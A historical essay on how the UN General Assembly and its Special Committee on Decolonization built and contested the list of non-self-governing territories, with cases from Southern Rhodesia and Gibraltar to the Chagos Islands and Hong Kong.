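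Many sponsors had good reasons to want this result. The Congo had become independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and eleven days later its richest province, Katanga, declared its own independence with Belgian support. New African governments had inherited colonial borders that enclosed dozens of peoples, and they feared that former rulers would encourage secession and keep the mines.

But some members read paragraph 6 as protecting their claims to territory they did not hold. Guatemala, which claimed British Honduras, proposed adding that self-determination could not impair a state's right to recover territory. It withdrew the amendment after Indonesia said that paragraph 6 already covered the point. Indonesia was thinking of West New Guinea, which the Dutch still governed. On this reading, the inhabitants of a listed territory may have no choice if a neighbour can show that the territory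 was once part of its country.

Several governments held this position. In 1960 eight, among them India, Burma and the Soviet Union, told the UN that they regarded West New Guinea as an integral part of Indonesia. United Nations records show that six, including Indonesia and Iraq, stated that they recognised no sovereignty over Mauritania except Morocco's, though Mauritania became independent that November. The same governments voted for a text that included the right of all peoples to determine their own status but also allowed these territorial claims.

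### Southern Rhodesia

Britain had left Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, off its list in 1946. The colony had governed its internal affairs since 1923, after an almost entirely white electorate voted against joining South Africa. In the early 1960s it had about 220,000 white residents and more than three million Africans. A 1961 constitution gave Africans a realistic chance of winning 15 of the 65 seats in its parliament.

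The British government argued that the colony was already self-governing. By a decades-old convention, the parliament in London did not legislate on the colony's internal affairs without the colony's consent, and the colony's government did not have to send London any statistics. Britain seems to have prepared this argument in advance. In the 1960 debate on the principles, it had insisted that in "very rare cases" constitutional relations might prevent it from sending the UN any information. Nigeria's delegate wanted a clause limiting this exception to territories whose constitutions gave all inhabitants the vote, but the Assembly left it out.

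On 28 June 1962 the Assembly in effect applied Nigeria's condition anyway. In Resolution 1747 (XVI), it affirmed that Southern Rhodesia was a Non-Self-Governing Territory and asked Britain to call a conference of all political parties to replace the 1961 constitution and secure the rights of the majority. The vote was 73 to 1, with South Africa against and 27 abstentions. Britain, which denied that the Assembly had authority over the matter, took no part. Sir Hugh Foot, who had spoken for Britain in the Fourth Committee, resigned that October because he could not defend his government's policy on Southern Rhodesia.

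Britain's account of the constitution was broadly accurate, since London did not run Southern Rhodesia from day to day. For the same reason, Principle V fits the case badly. It concerns a territory's subordination to a distant state, and the Africans of Southern Rhodesia were subordinate mainly to their white neighbours. The Assembly relied on the Charter's reference to "peoples" who lack a full measure of self-government. About one resident in sixteen held nearly all the power, so the people as a whole hardly governed themselves. This listing had the strongest moral case of all the early listings against a ruler's will, although it fit the written test least closely.

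### Who made up the new majority

Seventeen states joined the UN in 1960, all of them African except Cyprus, and membership rose to 99. Duarte Silva describes this as the moment when the balance of forces turned against Portugal. But the new members cast only 14 of the 68 votes in favour of resolution 1542, which would have passed without them by 54 to 6, far above two-thirds.

Older members had changed their positions. Thirty states had voted against the much milder text of November 1957, but only six opposed naming Portugal's territories in 1960. Ireland, which had backed Portugal in February 1957, now co-sponsored the principles and voted to list Portugal's territories. Sweden's delegate explained in 1961 that her country had first thought the decision was Portugal's to take and had hoped that Portugal would decide rightly given time, but had given up. Britain and the United States went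 from supporting Portugal to abstaining. New members probably influenced these shifts indirectly, because the large powers wanted good relations with them and the subject took up much of the session.

The common claim that the process became fairer once former colonies had a large share of the votes is clearly true in one respect. Until 1960 a government could keep a people off the list by saying nothing, but afterwards other states could overrule it. The Assembly also became more willing to hear petitioners. In 1953 the Fourth Committee refused to hear opponents of Puerto Rico's new status, but the committee that the Assembly set up on Portugal's territories in 1961 could receive petitions and question petitioners, which gave Angolans and Mozambicans a hearing that the earlier Assembly would not have given them.

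The Assembly's approach was less fair between one people and another. The states that joined in 1960 had as strong an interest as India or Mexico in excluding peoples within independent states from Chapter XI, and the written criteria now excluded those peoples. Some members also gained from particular listings. India sponsored the resolution that named Goa, then took Goa by force in December 1961 without consulting its inhabitants. Boland's complaint about double standards was still sound after the majority changed, although the old majority had voted by alliance just as often.

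The Assembly was also harder on Portugal than on stronger states. France, a permanent member of the Security Council, stopped reporting on the Comoros and French Somaliland in 1957. When Mexico and Ghana raised the missing reports in 1960, France's delegate answered that his country no longer administered any colonies, because these territories had internal autonomy. This answer was no better than Portugal's, but the Assembly did not name any French territory that year.

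## The Special Committee draws up its own list, 1961 to 1970

Until 1961 the General Assembly had dealt with reluctant colonial powers one at a time. That September the Soviet Union asked it to examine how governments were carrying out the 1960 Declaration as a whole, and proposed that colonial powers give up all their colonies by the end of 1962. Thirty-eight Asian and African states proposed a resolution with no deadline, which the Assembly adopted on 27 November as resolution 1654 (XVI), by 97 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. The resolution created a committee of 17 states, now known as the Special Committee on Decolonization, to examine how far governments were applying the Declaration and make recommendations. The committee began with Southern Rhodesia, and the Assembly relied on its findings when it listed that colony in June 1962.

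### Who had the seats

For the new committee, the Assembly dropped the old rule that reporting and non-reporting states have equal numbers of seats, and let its President, Mongi Slim of Tunisia, appoint the members. In December 1962 the Assembly added seven seats.

| Group | Members appointed in January 1962 | Members added | Seats out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ethiopia, Madagascar, Mali, Tanganyika, Tunisia | Ivory Coast, Sierra Leone | 7 |
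| Asia | Cambodia, India, Syria | Iran, Iraq | 5 |
| Western states | Australia, Italy, United Kingdom, United States | Denmark | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | Poland, Soviet Union, Yugoslavia | Bulgaria | 4 |
| Latin America | Uruguay, Venezuela | Chile | 3 |

Of the committee's members, only Australia, Britain and the United States governed territories that it would discuss. This composition gave the Assembly's anti-colonial majority control of the committee. In *The United Nations and the Problem of Decolonization*, Mazzeo (1969) considers the composition the committee's most important innovation. According to United Nations records, Denmark's delegate warned the Assembly before the vote on the extra seats that intolerance would not help, but he voted for the seats.

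Britain abstained on both resolutions but took its seat on the Special Committee. *Committee of 24*, an internal UK government paper from the early 1970s, explains that Britain hoped to influence the other members and win some understanding of its difficulties. Britain also told the UN that it would accept no intervention in its territories.

By the end of 1963 the Assembly had abolished the separate committees on South West Africa, Angola, the Portuguese territories and colonial information, and given their work to the Special Committee. Only the Trusteeship Council still dealt with colonial questions independently.

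Governments also bargained over seats. In 1969 a UN under-secretary, Issoufou Djermakoye, told American diplomats that a Venezuelan would become chairman with African agreement. In return, he expected the Latin Americans to support Algeria for the seat Australia had just given up. The State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the United Nations* also records that he had spent two hours persuading an Egyptian delegate to accept a milder text on New Guinea.

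### Consensus, petitioners and missions

The first chairman was C. S. Jha, the Indian diplomat who had led the Committee of Six. He announced that the committee would try to reach agreement without voting, but would vote whenever a member thought it necessary.

Agreement reached this way could hide a good deal of doubt. In August 1963, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1963) complained about "otherwise responsible" members who recognised in private that the territories differed greatly, but said they could not avoid supporting immediate independence once someone demanded it. The Americans thought Fiji was the worst case, because many indigenous Fijians feared that independence would bring rule by the larger population of Indian descent. They also feared that hasty resolutions on Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland might lead South Africa to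 absorb them. The United States was hardly neutral, since it expected the committee to examine American territories within months. But its complaint was about what members had told its diplomats, and Britain described the committee in much the same way.

The committee could hear petitioners, which the old information committee could not. According to Mazzeo, it received 197 communications and heard 50 petitioners in 1965. It also travelled to meet them, and in 1966 it held 40 of its 90 meetings in Africa. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in May 1969 it heard liberation movements from southern Africa in Kinshasa, Lusaka and Dar es Salaam. Peoples without their own government could now put their case in person, though the committee could seldom check how many people a petitioner spoke for.

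A visiting mission could have checked, but only with the administering power's permission. New Zealand invited the UN to the Cook Islands in 1965, and Spain invited it to Equatorial Guinea in 1966. The United States, France and Portugal refused every request in the 1960s. Britain told Parliament that it had agreed to only one of many requests, for a mission to Aden in 1967 (Hansard, 1969). The visit coincided with violent unrest, and the mission's report was highly critical of Britain.

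Britain refused a mission to Fiji that year mainly because the leader of the majority party there had publicly opposed one. This was a respectable reason, since missions were meant to find out what the inhabitants wanted. But it let the politicians whom Britain already recognised block a visit that would have been most useful to Fijians who disagreed with them.

### The list of 64 territories

In 1963 the committee compiled a "preliminary list" of 64 territories to which the 1960 Declaration applied, and attached it to its annual report. That December the Assembly approved the report and gave the committee the job of studying Article 73(e) information, which in practice merged the committee's list with the older list of territories under Chapter XI.

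The names came from four places:

- territories on which governments were already reporting, which made up most of the list and now included Spain's colonies;
- territories that the Assembly had listed over their rulers' objections, namely Southern Rhodesia and Portugal's possessions, without Goa and Ajudá, which India and Dahomey had seized in 1961;
- the remaining trust territories;
- South West Africa, which South Africa had refused to place under trusteeship.

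The committee had therefore combined several existing groups of territories without making a new survey of the world. United Nations records show that in December 1963 one delegate expressed reservations about the list, which he said had "undoubtedly" been drawn up from the reports of "colonialist" states. He was largely right. If a government had stopped reporting on a territory before the Assembly claimed the power to judge such decisions, the territory was usually left off the list. France, for example, had stopped reporting on New Caledonia and French Polynesia in 1947, and neither was on the 1963 list.

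The committee also left out Puerto Rico. The State Department noted with relief that the committee's officers had "resisted pressures" to take up the island. The list included no people within the continuous territory of an independent state. It included Hong Kong and Macau, which the Assembly removed in 1972.

### Soviet rule over other nations

Western governments had already tried to turn the argument about colonialism against the Soviet Union. In September 1960 Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, challenged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the Assembly to allow free elections in the nations under his control, naming the Ukrainians and the Baltic peoples. In October a Philippine delegate, Lorenzo Sumulong, said that the Soviet Union had swallowed up the peoples of Eastern Europe. In the uproar, Frederick Boland of Ireland, now the Assembly's President, broke his gavel calling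 for order. On 25 November 1961, two days before the Assembly created the Special Committee, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson circulated a memorandum describing the Soviet Union as a colonial empire.

These governments had some support in the text of the 1960 Declaration. Paragraph 5 covers trust territories, Non-Self-Governing Territories and "all other territories which have not yet attained independence", which, read literally, includes Uzbekistan and Ukraine.

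The Soviet Union replied that its republics had joined freely, enjoyed equal rights and could leave under its constitution, and that Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own seats at the UN. This answer was weak because no republic could hold a free vote on leaving, but most Asian and African members did not want to challenge it. They saw the subject as a Cold War distraction from Angola and Rhodesia, and the Soviet Union voted with them on both. They also had peoples within their own borders who might have used the same reading of paragraph 5.

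Western governments did not press the matter as hard as their speeches suggested. None of them submitted a draft resolution to list a Soviet territory. To do so, Britain and France would have had to accept that the Assembly could list a territory against the will of the state that governed it, which they had always denied. The United States would have had to explain why the same test did not apply to Puerto Rico or the Navajo. A Western delegate, or one friendly to the West, defended the West's record more simply by telling the Assembly in 1963 that practically all the UN's new members had been colonies of Western European states, according to United Nations records.

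The Baltic states were a special difficulty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were independent until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. The United States never recognised the annexation and held that they were still states under occupation. Listing them would have conflicted with this position, because it would have treated them as Soviet possessions awaiting self-government.

### Oman and French Somaliland

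In 1965 Oman and French Somaliland joined the list, although no government was reporting on either.

Oman, then called Muscat and Oman, was a sultanate that Britain regarded as independent. It had made treaties with foreign governments since the early nineteenth century. But British officers commanded the sultan's army, Britain had air bases there and paid subsidies, and in the late 1950s British forces had helped the sultan defeat a rebellion in the interior led by a rival ruler, the imam. Arab states took up the imam's cause at the UN. In December 1965 the Assembly recognised the right of the territory's people to self-determination, blamed the British presence for preventing them from exercising it, and asked the Special Committee to examine the case.

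In 1967 the Assembly called for Britain's military withdrawal from Oman. The Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *UN fourth committee debate*, which describes a British file on the affair, records that Britain's delegation withdrew from the Special Committee's discussions of Oman. Oman joined the UN in 1971 and left the list.

Oman was arguably not independent in practice. But Britain also supported other rulers with troops and subsidies, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe, and the Assembly did not list those rulers' countries. Hungary, for example, had no supporters with a number of votes comparable to that of the Arab states that spoke for Oman.

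French Somaliland, now Djibouti, fit the written criteria much better. It was a colony on the Horn of Africa, and France had stopped reporting on it in 1957. After riots during President Charles de Gaulle's visit in 1966, France announced a referendum. The Assembly asked for UN supervision, but France refused. In March 1967 about 60 per cent of voters chose to stay with France, after the authorities had expelled thousands of Somalis and kept others off the electoral roll. The territory remained on the list until it became independent in 1977.

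France had stopped reporting on the Comoros in the same year, but they were not listed until 1972, after the Organization of African Unity (OAU) had instructed the African group at the UN in 1971 to get them included. The two territories had much the same legal status, so the seven-year gap between their listings is hard to explain by any principle. Unlike the Comoros, French Somaliland had riots, a port and railway that Ethiopia depended on, and a neighbour, Somalia, that wanted it.

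### The Cook Islands and the West Indies

The committee had to decide whether it would ever accept a status other than independence. The Cook Islands, a New Zealand territory of fifteen islands and about 20,000 people, were a favourable first case.

New Zealand offered the Cook Islanders a constitution under which they would run their internal affairs while New Zealand handled foreign relations. It invited the UN to watch the election of April 1965, and a Sudanese jurist, Omar Adeel, led the mission. There was no separate referendum on the new status, but the Cook Islands Party, which supported association with New Zealand, won 14 of the 22 seats, and its leader, Albert Henry, became premier. Mazzeo records that he then told the Special Committee that the islanders could change their status on their own by a two-thirds vote.

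On 16 December 1965 the Assembly agreed, in resolution 2064 (XX), that New Zealand no longer had to report on the Cook Islands. The Assembly kept a responsibility to help the islanders achieve full independence if they ever wanted it.

In 1967 Britain offered a similar arrangement to six small Caribbean colonies: Antigua, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla, St Lucia and St Vincent. St Vincent joined later than the others. These West Indies Associated States governed themselves internally, while Britain kept control of defence and foreign affairs. Britain told the UN they had reached a full measure of self-government and that it would stop reporting on them. The committee disagreed and continued to examine them, as the United Nations' *Declaration on Independence for Colonial Countries and Peoples* records for 1967.

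| | Cook Islands, 1965 | West Indies Associated States, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the new status | A newly elected legislature, after an election on the issue | The existing legislatures |
| UN observers | Yes, at New Zealand's invitation | None |
| Way out of the association | Open to the islanders without New Zealand's consent | Open to the islanders without Britain's consent |
| Power to make laws from outside | New Zealand needed the islanders' request and consent | Britain could legislate on defence and foreign affairs without consent |
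| Decision | Removed from the list | Kept on the list |

These differences justify part of the committee's decision. The principles in resolution 1541 require informed and democratic consent, and New Zealand had let outsiders check for that consent, while Britain had not. But the committee could have asked Britain for an observed vote and promised to accept the result. Most of its members preferred independence anyway. Each of the six territories stayed on the list until it became independent or, in Anguilla's case, returned to direct British rule.

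Anguilla had about 6,000 people and had never wanted to be governed from St Kitts. In May 1967 its inhabitants expelled the St Kitts police, and in July they voted 1,813 to 5 to leave the new state. Jeremiah Gumbs, their representative in New York, took their case to the UN. Their demand did not fit the committee's usual categories, because they wanted to separate from a neighbouring island and many were content to stay British. Britain landed troops in 1969, to a mostly friendly reception, and formally separated Anguilla from St Kitts in 1980. Anguilla is still on the list under its own name.

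### Britain and the United States leave

The United States had considered leaving the Special Committee as early as 1963. Australia left in 1969 and Italy in 1970. In October 1970 the Assembly marked the Declaration's tenth anniversary with a programme of action, resolution 2621 (XXV). In it, the Assembly declared that the continuation of colonialism was a crime and that colonial peoples had a right to struggle by all necessary means against powers that suppressed them by force.

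Britain notified the UN on 11 January 1971 that it was withdrawing from the Special Committee, and the United States left at the same time. British diplomats had told the Americans two days earlier and asked them to keep the news quiet until Britain delivered its letter, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1971). The British government announced the decision on 12 January in answer to an arranged question in Parliament. The minister doubted that the committee "can offer any constructive help in resolving the remaining problems" and called the programme "thoroughly unrealistic", as Hansard's *United Nations Committee of 24* records. The State Department's official history attributes the American departure to frustration with the committee's "increasingly radical tone".

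British officials wrote in internal government papers that Britain and the United States could not influence a committee with an overwhelming Asian, African and Communist majority. They also complained that the committee neglected the smaller territories and became preoccupied with southern Africa.

The complaint about small territories is only partly fair. Mazzeo found that the committee paid them little attention at first. But in 1966 it discussed 51 territories, and by 1968 it recognised that small size, small populations and weak economies created special problems. One member had argued in 1967 that such conditions, rather than ill will by the administering powers, usually explained slow progress. The committee also asked for a study of whether small territories could become self-governing entities associated with the UN itself. The British and Americans left just as some members were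 beginning to express views the two countries had wanted to hear.

Britain went on sending information. In 1974 it agreed to attend discussions of its own territories again, but did not rejoin the committee. It also kept what Hansard (1974) calls "the ultimate right to decide" whether a visiting mission was desirable. Its officials still objected to the committee's insistence on independence or, in the words of another UK government paper, "incorporation into a neighbouring state", regardless of what the inhabitants wanted. The quoted phrase referred to disputes like those over Gibraltar and the Falkland Islands.

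### Two territories that other states claim

Spain ceded Gibraltar to Britain in the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713, nine years after an Anglo-Dutch force captured it. Britain has held the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, since 1833, when it expelled an Argentine garrison. In the mid-1960s Gibraltar had about 25,000 inhabitants and the Falklands about 2,000, and in both places nearly everyone wanted to remain British.

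Spain and Argentina agreed with the committee that Gibraltar and the Falklands were colonies, and did not try to take them off the list. Each argued that decolonizing the territory it claimed meant returning it. The committee took up Gibraltar in 1963 and the Falklands in 1964. In both cases, the committee and the Assembly called for talks between Britain and the country claiming the territory.

| Date | Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Main request |
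|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 1965 | 2065 (XX), Falklands | 94, 0, 14 | Britain and Argentina should negotiate, bearing in mind the "interests" of the population |
| 16 December 1965 | 2070 (XX), Gibraltar | 96, 0, 11 | Britain and Spain should begin talks without delay |
| 20 December 1966 | 2231 (XXI), Gibraltar | 101, 0, 14 | They should continue, and Britain should speed up decolonization in consultation with Spain |
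| 19 December 1967 | 2353 (XXII), Gibraltar | 73, 19, 27 | They should resume talks; the referendum of 1967 contravened the previous resolution |
| 18 December 1968 | 2429 (XXIII), Gibraltar | 67, 18, 34 | Britain should end the colonial situation by 1 October 1969 |

### Wishes and interests

The Assembly asked the negotiators to consider the inhabitants' "interests" and did not mention their wishes. If only interests count, the two governments can agree on a transfer against the inhabitants' wishes, as long as it protects such things as their homes, jobs, language and laws. Spain made such an offer in May 1966. Gibraltarians would keep their British nationality, their jobs and a special legal status, and Britain would keep a military base, but Spain would have sovereignty.

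Both sides could cite Article 73 of the Charter, which makes the inhabitants' interests paramount but also requires the governing state to take account of their political aspirations. Britain argued that people are the best judges of their own interests. In its referendum of September 1967, it therefore asked Gibraltarians whether Spanish sovereignty on the terms Spain had offered or a continued link with Britain would better serve their interests. They chose the link with Britain by 12,138 votes to 44.

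Britain had invited the Special Committee to observe. According to the UK government, the committee declined because it supported Spain's claim. A Commonwealth team observed the vote instead. The committee had already declared that holding the referendum would contradict the Assembly's 1966 resolution. Yet on the day it adopted that resolution, the Assembly also asked France for a UN-supervised referendum in French Somaliland.

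Spain and Argentina explained this apparent inconsistency by arguing that self-determination belongs to peoples, and that neither population was a people. They said Britain had seized each place, the earlier residents had left, and the current population had come with the occupier or under its protection. Most of Gibraltar's Spanish inhabitants had moved to nearby San Roque in 1704. In 1964 Argentina's delegate, José María Ruda, told the committee that if such a population could vote on sovereignty, a state could take land by force, settle it and then have its own settlers confirm its title.

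Both governments relied on paragraph 6 of the 1960 Declaration, the clause on territorial integrity. Spain added that in the Treaty of Utrecht it had ceded only Gibraltar's town, port and fortifications, not the isthmus where the airport now stands. The treaty also gives Spain the first claim if Britain gives up Gibraltar.

Ruda's argument is good against recent conquests but much weaker after four or more generations, when the inhabitants have no other home. Settlers and their descendants also built most of Argentina, and the Assembly had accepted a vote in Hawaii in which settlers' descendants took part. The Assembly had refused to let a settler minority decide for everyone in Southern Rhodesia, but those settlers were overruling three million Africans, while the Falkland Islanders were not overruling anyone else who lived on the islands. Paragraph 6 is also an awkward basis for the claims,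 because it condemns attempts to disrupt a country's territory, and Spain had signed Gibraltar away 247 years before the Assembly adopted the paragraph.

In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, the International Court of Justice said that the Assembly had sometimes decided not to consult inhabitants because it considered that "a certain population did not constitute a 'people' entitled to self-determination". The Court endorsed neither claim, and it did not say which populations it meant or how the Assembly was supposed to recognise them.

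Latin American members supported Argentina as a neighbour and Spain as a related country, while many of the votes against the 1967 text came from the Commonwealth. Spain also worked for African support. It let the UN into Equatorial Guinea and gave the territory independence in 1968. When Spain stopped pressing the Gibraltar question in the Assembly in 1969, its votes on colonial issues changed abruptly. According to the State Department, Djermakoye told the Americans that African delegates had concluded Spain was "cynical and hypocritical". His account suggests that Spain had been trading votes on other countries' colonies for votes on Gibraltar. Support for the Gibraltar resolutions had already fallen from 101 votes to 67 in two years, as the texts became harsher.

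### The Falkland Islands after 1965

Britain came close to accepting the distinction between wishes and interests. In August 1968 British and Argentine officials agreed on a draft memorandum under which Britain would recognise Argentine sovereignty once it was satisfied that Argentina's guarantees secured the islanders' interests. The islanders and their supporters in Parliament protested, and the British government dropped the draft that December.

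The committee also deferred to Argentina over access to the Falkland Islands. According to a UK government paper, British officials believed that the committee would not agree to visit "unless the Argentine so wished". Argentina invaded in April 1982, and Britain retook the islands in June after a war that killed about 900 people. In 1985 Britain asked the Assembly to add a reference to self-determination to its resolution on the islands, but the Assembly refused.

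In 2013 the islanders voted by 1,513 to 3 to remain a British territory. Argentina dismissed the result on the same grounds as in 1964. The vote made the islanders' wishes clear, but it can't settle whether those wishes decide sovereignty.

One later vote supports Britain's position. In 2008 the Fourth Committee considered a general text on decolonization that would have given self-determination primacy only in territories without a sovereignty dispute. The Committee voted 61 to 40, with 47 abstentions, to delete that limitation. The Assembly has therefore declined to turn the exception it applied to Gibraltar and the Falklands into a general rule, though it has never withdrawn its resolutions on either territory.

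### Gibraltar asks to leave the list

Spain closed the land border with Gibraltar in June 1969 and did not fully reopen it until 1985. Britain promised in the preamble to Gibraltar's 1969 constitution that it would never transfer the people to another state against their freely expressed wishes. In 2002 Gibraltarians rejected a plan for Britain and Spain to share sovereignty, by 17,900 votes to 187.

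On 15 June 2026 Gibraltar's chief minister, Fabian Picardo, asked the Special Committee to send a visiting mission and then to recommend removing the territory from the list. In his *Final Address to the United Nations Special Committee on Decolonisation* (Picardo, 2026), he blamed the long delay on two resolutions of the 1960s that General Francisco Franco's dictatorship had obtained by lobbying, and called them worthless. He argued that the committee's duty is to the people of the territories and "NOT to the claims of States". He also pointed to the new treaty between Britain and the European Union, which removes physical barriers at the border and leaves each side's position on sovereignty unchanged.

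Spain also regards the treaty as neutral on sovereignty and still relies on the Assembly's resolutions. At an earlier meeting, its delegate cited texts from the 1960s as precedents for direct talks between Britain and Spain, according to United Nations records. Franco's part in obtaining those texts does not invalidate them, since democratic Spain has maintained the claim and the Assembly still calls for a negotiated solution.

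Gibraltar's case for removal from the list is incomplete under resolution 1541, because Gibraltar is not independent, integrated into Britain or in free association with it. It has a strong elected government, but Britain appoints the governor and remains responsible for defence and foreign relations. Gibraltar could rely instead on the Assembly's 1970 declaration, which allows a wider choice of statuses. Britain could also give Gibraltar more power, although Britain holds that the Treaty of Utrecht rules out independence without Spain's consent. Neither step would meet Spain's objection that the Gibraltarians are not the people entitled to choose.

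## Peoples who were taken off the list or never put on it, 1961 to 2026

Gibraltar is on the list, so it can ask the Special Committee to reconsider its case. Other peoples have never had that opportunity. Britain kept the Chagos Islanders off the list by treating them as temporary workers, and China had Hong Kong and Macau removed from it. The Netherlands and Indonesia settled who would govern West Papua before anyone had asked its people. The Nagas and the Biafrans were not listed because they lived in states that had already become independent.

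### The Chagos Islands

The Chagos Archipelago is a group of more than 60 islands in the middle of the Indian Ocean. France ceded it and Mauritius to Britain in 1814, and Britain governed the archipelago from Mauritius. In the early 1960s between 1,000 and 2,000 people lived on the islands, mostly plantation workers and their families. Many were descendants of enslaved Africans whom French planters had brought there in the late eighteenth century.

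The United States wanted a military base in the region, on land whose population would not one day demand independence. On 23 September 1965, during talks in London on the independence of Mauritius, Prime Minister Harold Wilson met the Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam. According to a note prepared for Wilson, the aim was to "frighten him with hope", meaning hope of independence and fear that he might not get it unless he was sensible about Chagos. Ramgoolam gave way in return for £3 million and other promises. On 8 November Britain made the islands part of a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory.

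The new colony was far from Britain and its people were ethnically distinct from the British, so under the principles of 1960 Britain should have reported on it. But in 1966 the Colonial Office wanted to avoid the phrase "permanent inhabitants", because it would imply that the colony had a population whose democratic rights needed protection and which the UN would regard as its business. Officials considered calling the islanders "a floating population" instead. Sir Paul Gore-Booth, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that there would be "no indigenous population except seagulls". That September the Foreign Office produced a note called "Presentation of British Indian Ocean Territory in the United Nations", one of many papers that the Republic of Mauritius (2013) later filed in an arbitration against Britain.

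The official description was false, since some families had lived on the islands for generations. Britain then emptied the islands in the 1960s and 1970s, evicting as many as 2,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Britain sent the UN no reports on the colony, and the General Assembly never listed it separately.

The Fourth Committee took up its first draft resolution on Mauritius on 24 November 1965, sixteen days after Britain had detached the islands. Tanzania's delegate, Foum, said that paragraph 6 of the 1960 Declaration protected the territorial integrity of colonies. He warned that Britain would bring nuclear submarines into the Indian Ocean. India's delegate, Natwar Singh, opposed the dismemberment of a territory by an administering power for any reason. Both defended Mauritius's territory and a region free of foreign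 bases, but neither mentioned the people who lived on the islands. On 16 December the Assembly asked Britain, by 89 votes to none, with 18 abstentions, to take no action that would dismember Mauritius.

### Whose islands they are

Mauritius became independent in 1968 without Chagos and later claimed it back. At the Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on 25 February 2019. By 13 votes to 1, it found that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. It also found that the consent Mauritian leaders gave in 1965 to the islands' separation was not valid, because the leaders still depended on Britain and the people concerned had not been able to decide freely. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) summarises these findings. In May 2019 the Assembly voted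 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain withdraw within six months.

The Court used "the people concerned" to mean the people of Mauritius as a whole. It treated the islanders' return as a human rights matter and left it to the Assembly. The Assembly had made this outcome likely when it asked about the resettlement on Chagos of Mauritian "nationals, in particular those of Chagossian origin", because that wording already treated the islanders as Mauritians.

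Philippe Sands, who acted for Mauritius from 2010 to 2024, told a British parliamentary committee in February 2026 that he had drafted the question. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights implications of the UK-Mauritius agreement* (2026), sets out both sides clearly. Elodie Tranchez, of the UN Institute for Training and Research, thought a question framed around human rights might have produced a very different answer.

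Sands defended the rule that self-determination belongs to the whole population of a colony. Under any other rule, he said, Quebec could vote to leave Canada, or Scotland to leave the United Kingdom, without the consent of the rest of the country. The comparison is weak, because Quebec and Scotland are parts of independent states, while the issue in Chagos is how to divide a colony before independence. A better reason for the rule is that a colonial power could otherwise keep whichever parts of a colony it wanted, as Britain did with Chagos.

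Yuan Yi Zhu, of Leiden University, replied that the rule has exceptions. In 1974 the Ellice Islanders, who were part of the British colony of the Gilbert and Ellice Islands in the Pacific, voted by 3,799 to 293 to separate. UN observers were present, and the Assembly accepted the result. The two parts are now Kiribati and Tuvalu. Zhu argued that Britain had not asked the Chagossians what they wanted in 1965 and had deported them instead, and that someone should ask them now. His example shows that a colony can divide peacefully when the inhabitants of one part clearly want it to. But everyone concerned accepted that division, and Mauritius would oppose the separation of the Chagos Islands.

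Stephen Allen, of Queen Mary University of London, takes a position between the two. He regards the Chagossians as both a people in their own right and part of the Mauritian people. On this view, they are entitled to a say in decisions about the islands, but not to a separate state.

### A treaty between two states

On 22 May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would transfer sovereignty over all the Chagos Islands to Mauritius. Britain would lease back Diego Garcia, the largest island and the site of the American base, for at least 99 years, paying at least £120 million a year. Mauritius could resettle islanders on any island except Diego Garcia.

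The islanders were not a party to the treaty. Chagossian Voices (2026), an islanders' organisation, complains that nobody sought the whole community's consent to the court case either, and that only one group, the Chagos Refugees Group, had approved it. It says the Mauritians' right to self-determination has overshadowed the islanders' own rights. In February 2023, independent UN human rights experts wrote to the British and Mauritian governments about the islanders' lack of effective participation (UN experts, *Chagossians should be centre stage in negotiations between Mauritius and the UK*). The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee asked islanders for their opinions and published *Chagossian views on the UK-Mauritius Chagos Agreement* (2025) seven months after the treaty was signed.

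In December 2025 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, a body of 18 experts, asked both states to suspend ratification. It wanted them to obtain the islanders' free, prior and informed consent and respect their right to return, according to the American Society of International Law. The request is not binding. Tranchez, who has worked for several such committees, said she had never seen one ask two states to stop ratifying a treaty in this way.

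American opposition has delayed the treaty more than the islanders' complaint has. President Donald Trump's administration first welcomed the agreement, but Trump turned against it in January 2026, and the British bill to ratify it ran out of time in May. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain could not go ahead without American support. Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reported in November that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to "recast the arrangement". He and the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, whose father was premier in 1965, agreed to produce a joint plan by the end of December. Mauritius is considering legal action if that fails, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026).

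Mauritius insists on a place in any talks about the base. The Institute for Security Studies' *Mauritius* (2026) argues that the country tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers by offering Britain the lease. The islanders have even less influence than Mauritius. Le Défi Media Group's *Des Chagossiens du Royaume-Uni demandent au nouveau Premier ministre britannique d'abandonner* (2026) reported that in July some of those living in Britain asked Burnham to abandon ratification. Others support Mauritius, and nobody has held a vote to find out how many are on each side.

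### Hong Kong and Macau

Hong Kong was on the list but was later removed. Britain named it for the list in 1946 and reported on it from 1947, according to the confidential British paper *Cessation of Transmission of Information on Hong Kong under Article 73e*. The General Assembly listed Macau in 1960 over Portugal's objections.

The People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat at the UN in October 1971. Less than five months later the Permanent Representative of China to the United Nations, Huang Hua, asked the Special Committee to remove both territories. In his *Letter dated 8 March 1972* he argued as follows:

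1. Imperialist powers had imposed a series of unequal treaties on China.
2. Hong Kong and Macau were therefore Chinese territory under British and Portuguese occupation.
3. Their future was entirely a matter for China's sovereign decision.
4. They were not ordinary "colonial Territories" and did not belong on the list.

When the committee compiled its list in 1963, Bulgaria, Cambodia and the Soviet Union had already recorded reservations about including Hong Kong, for much the same reason. In 1972 the committee's working group took up the letter within two days but postponed a decision. It recommended removal on 17 May, and the full committee agreed in June.

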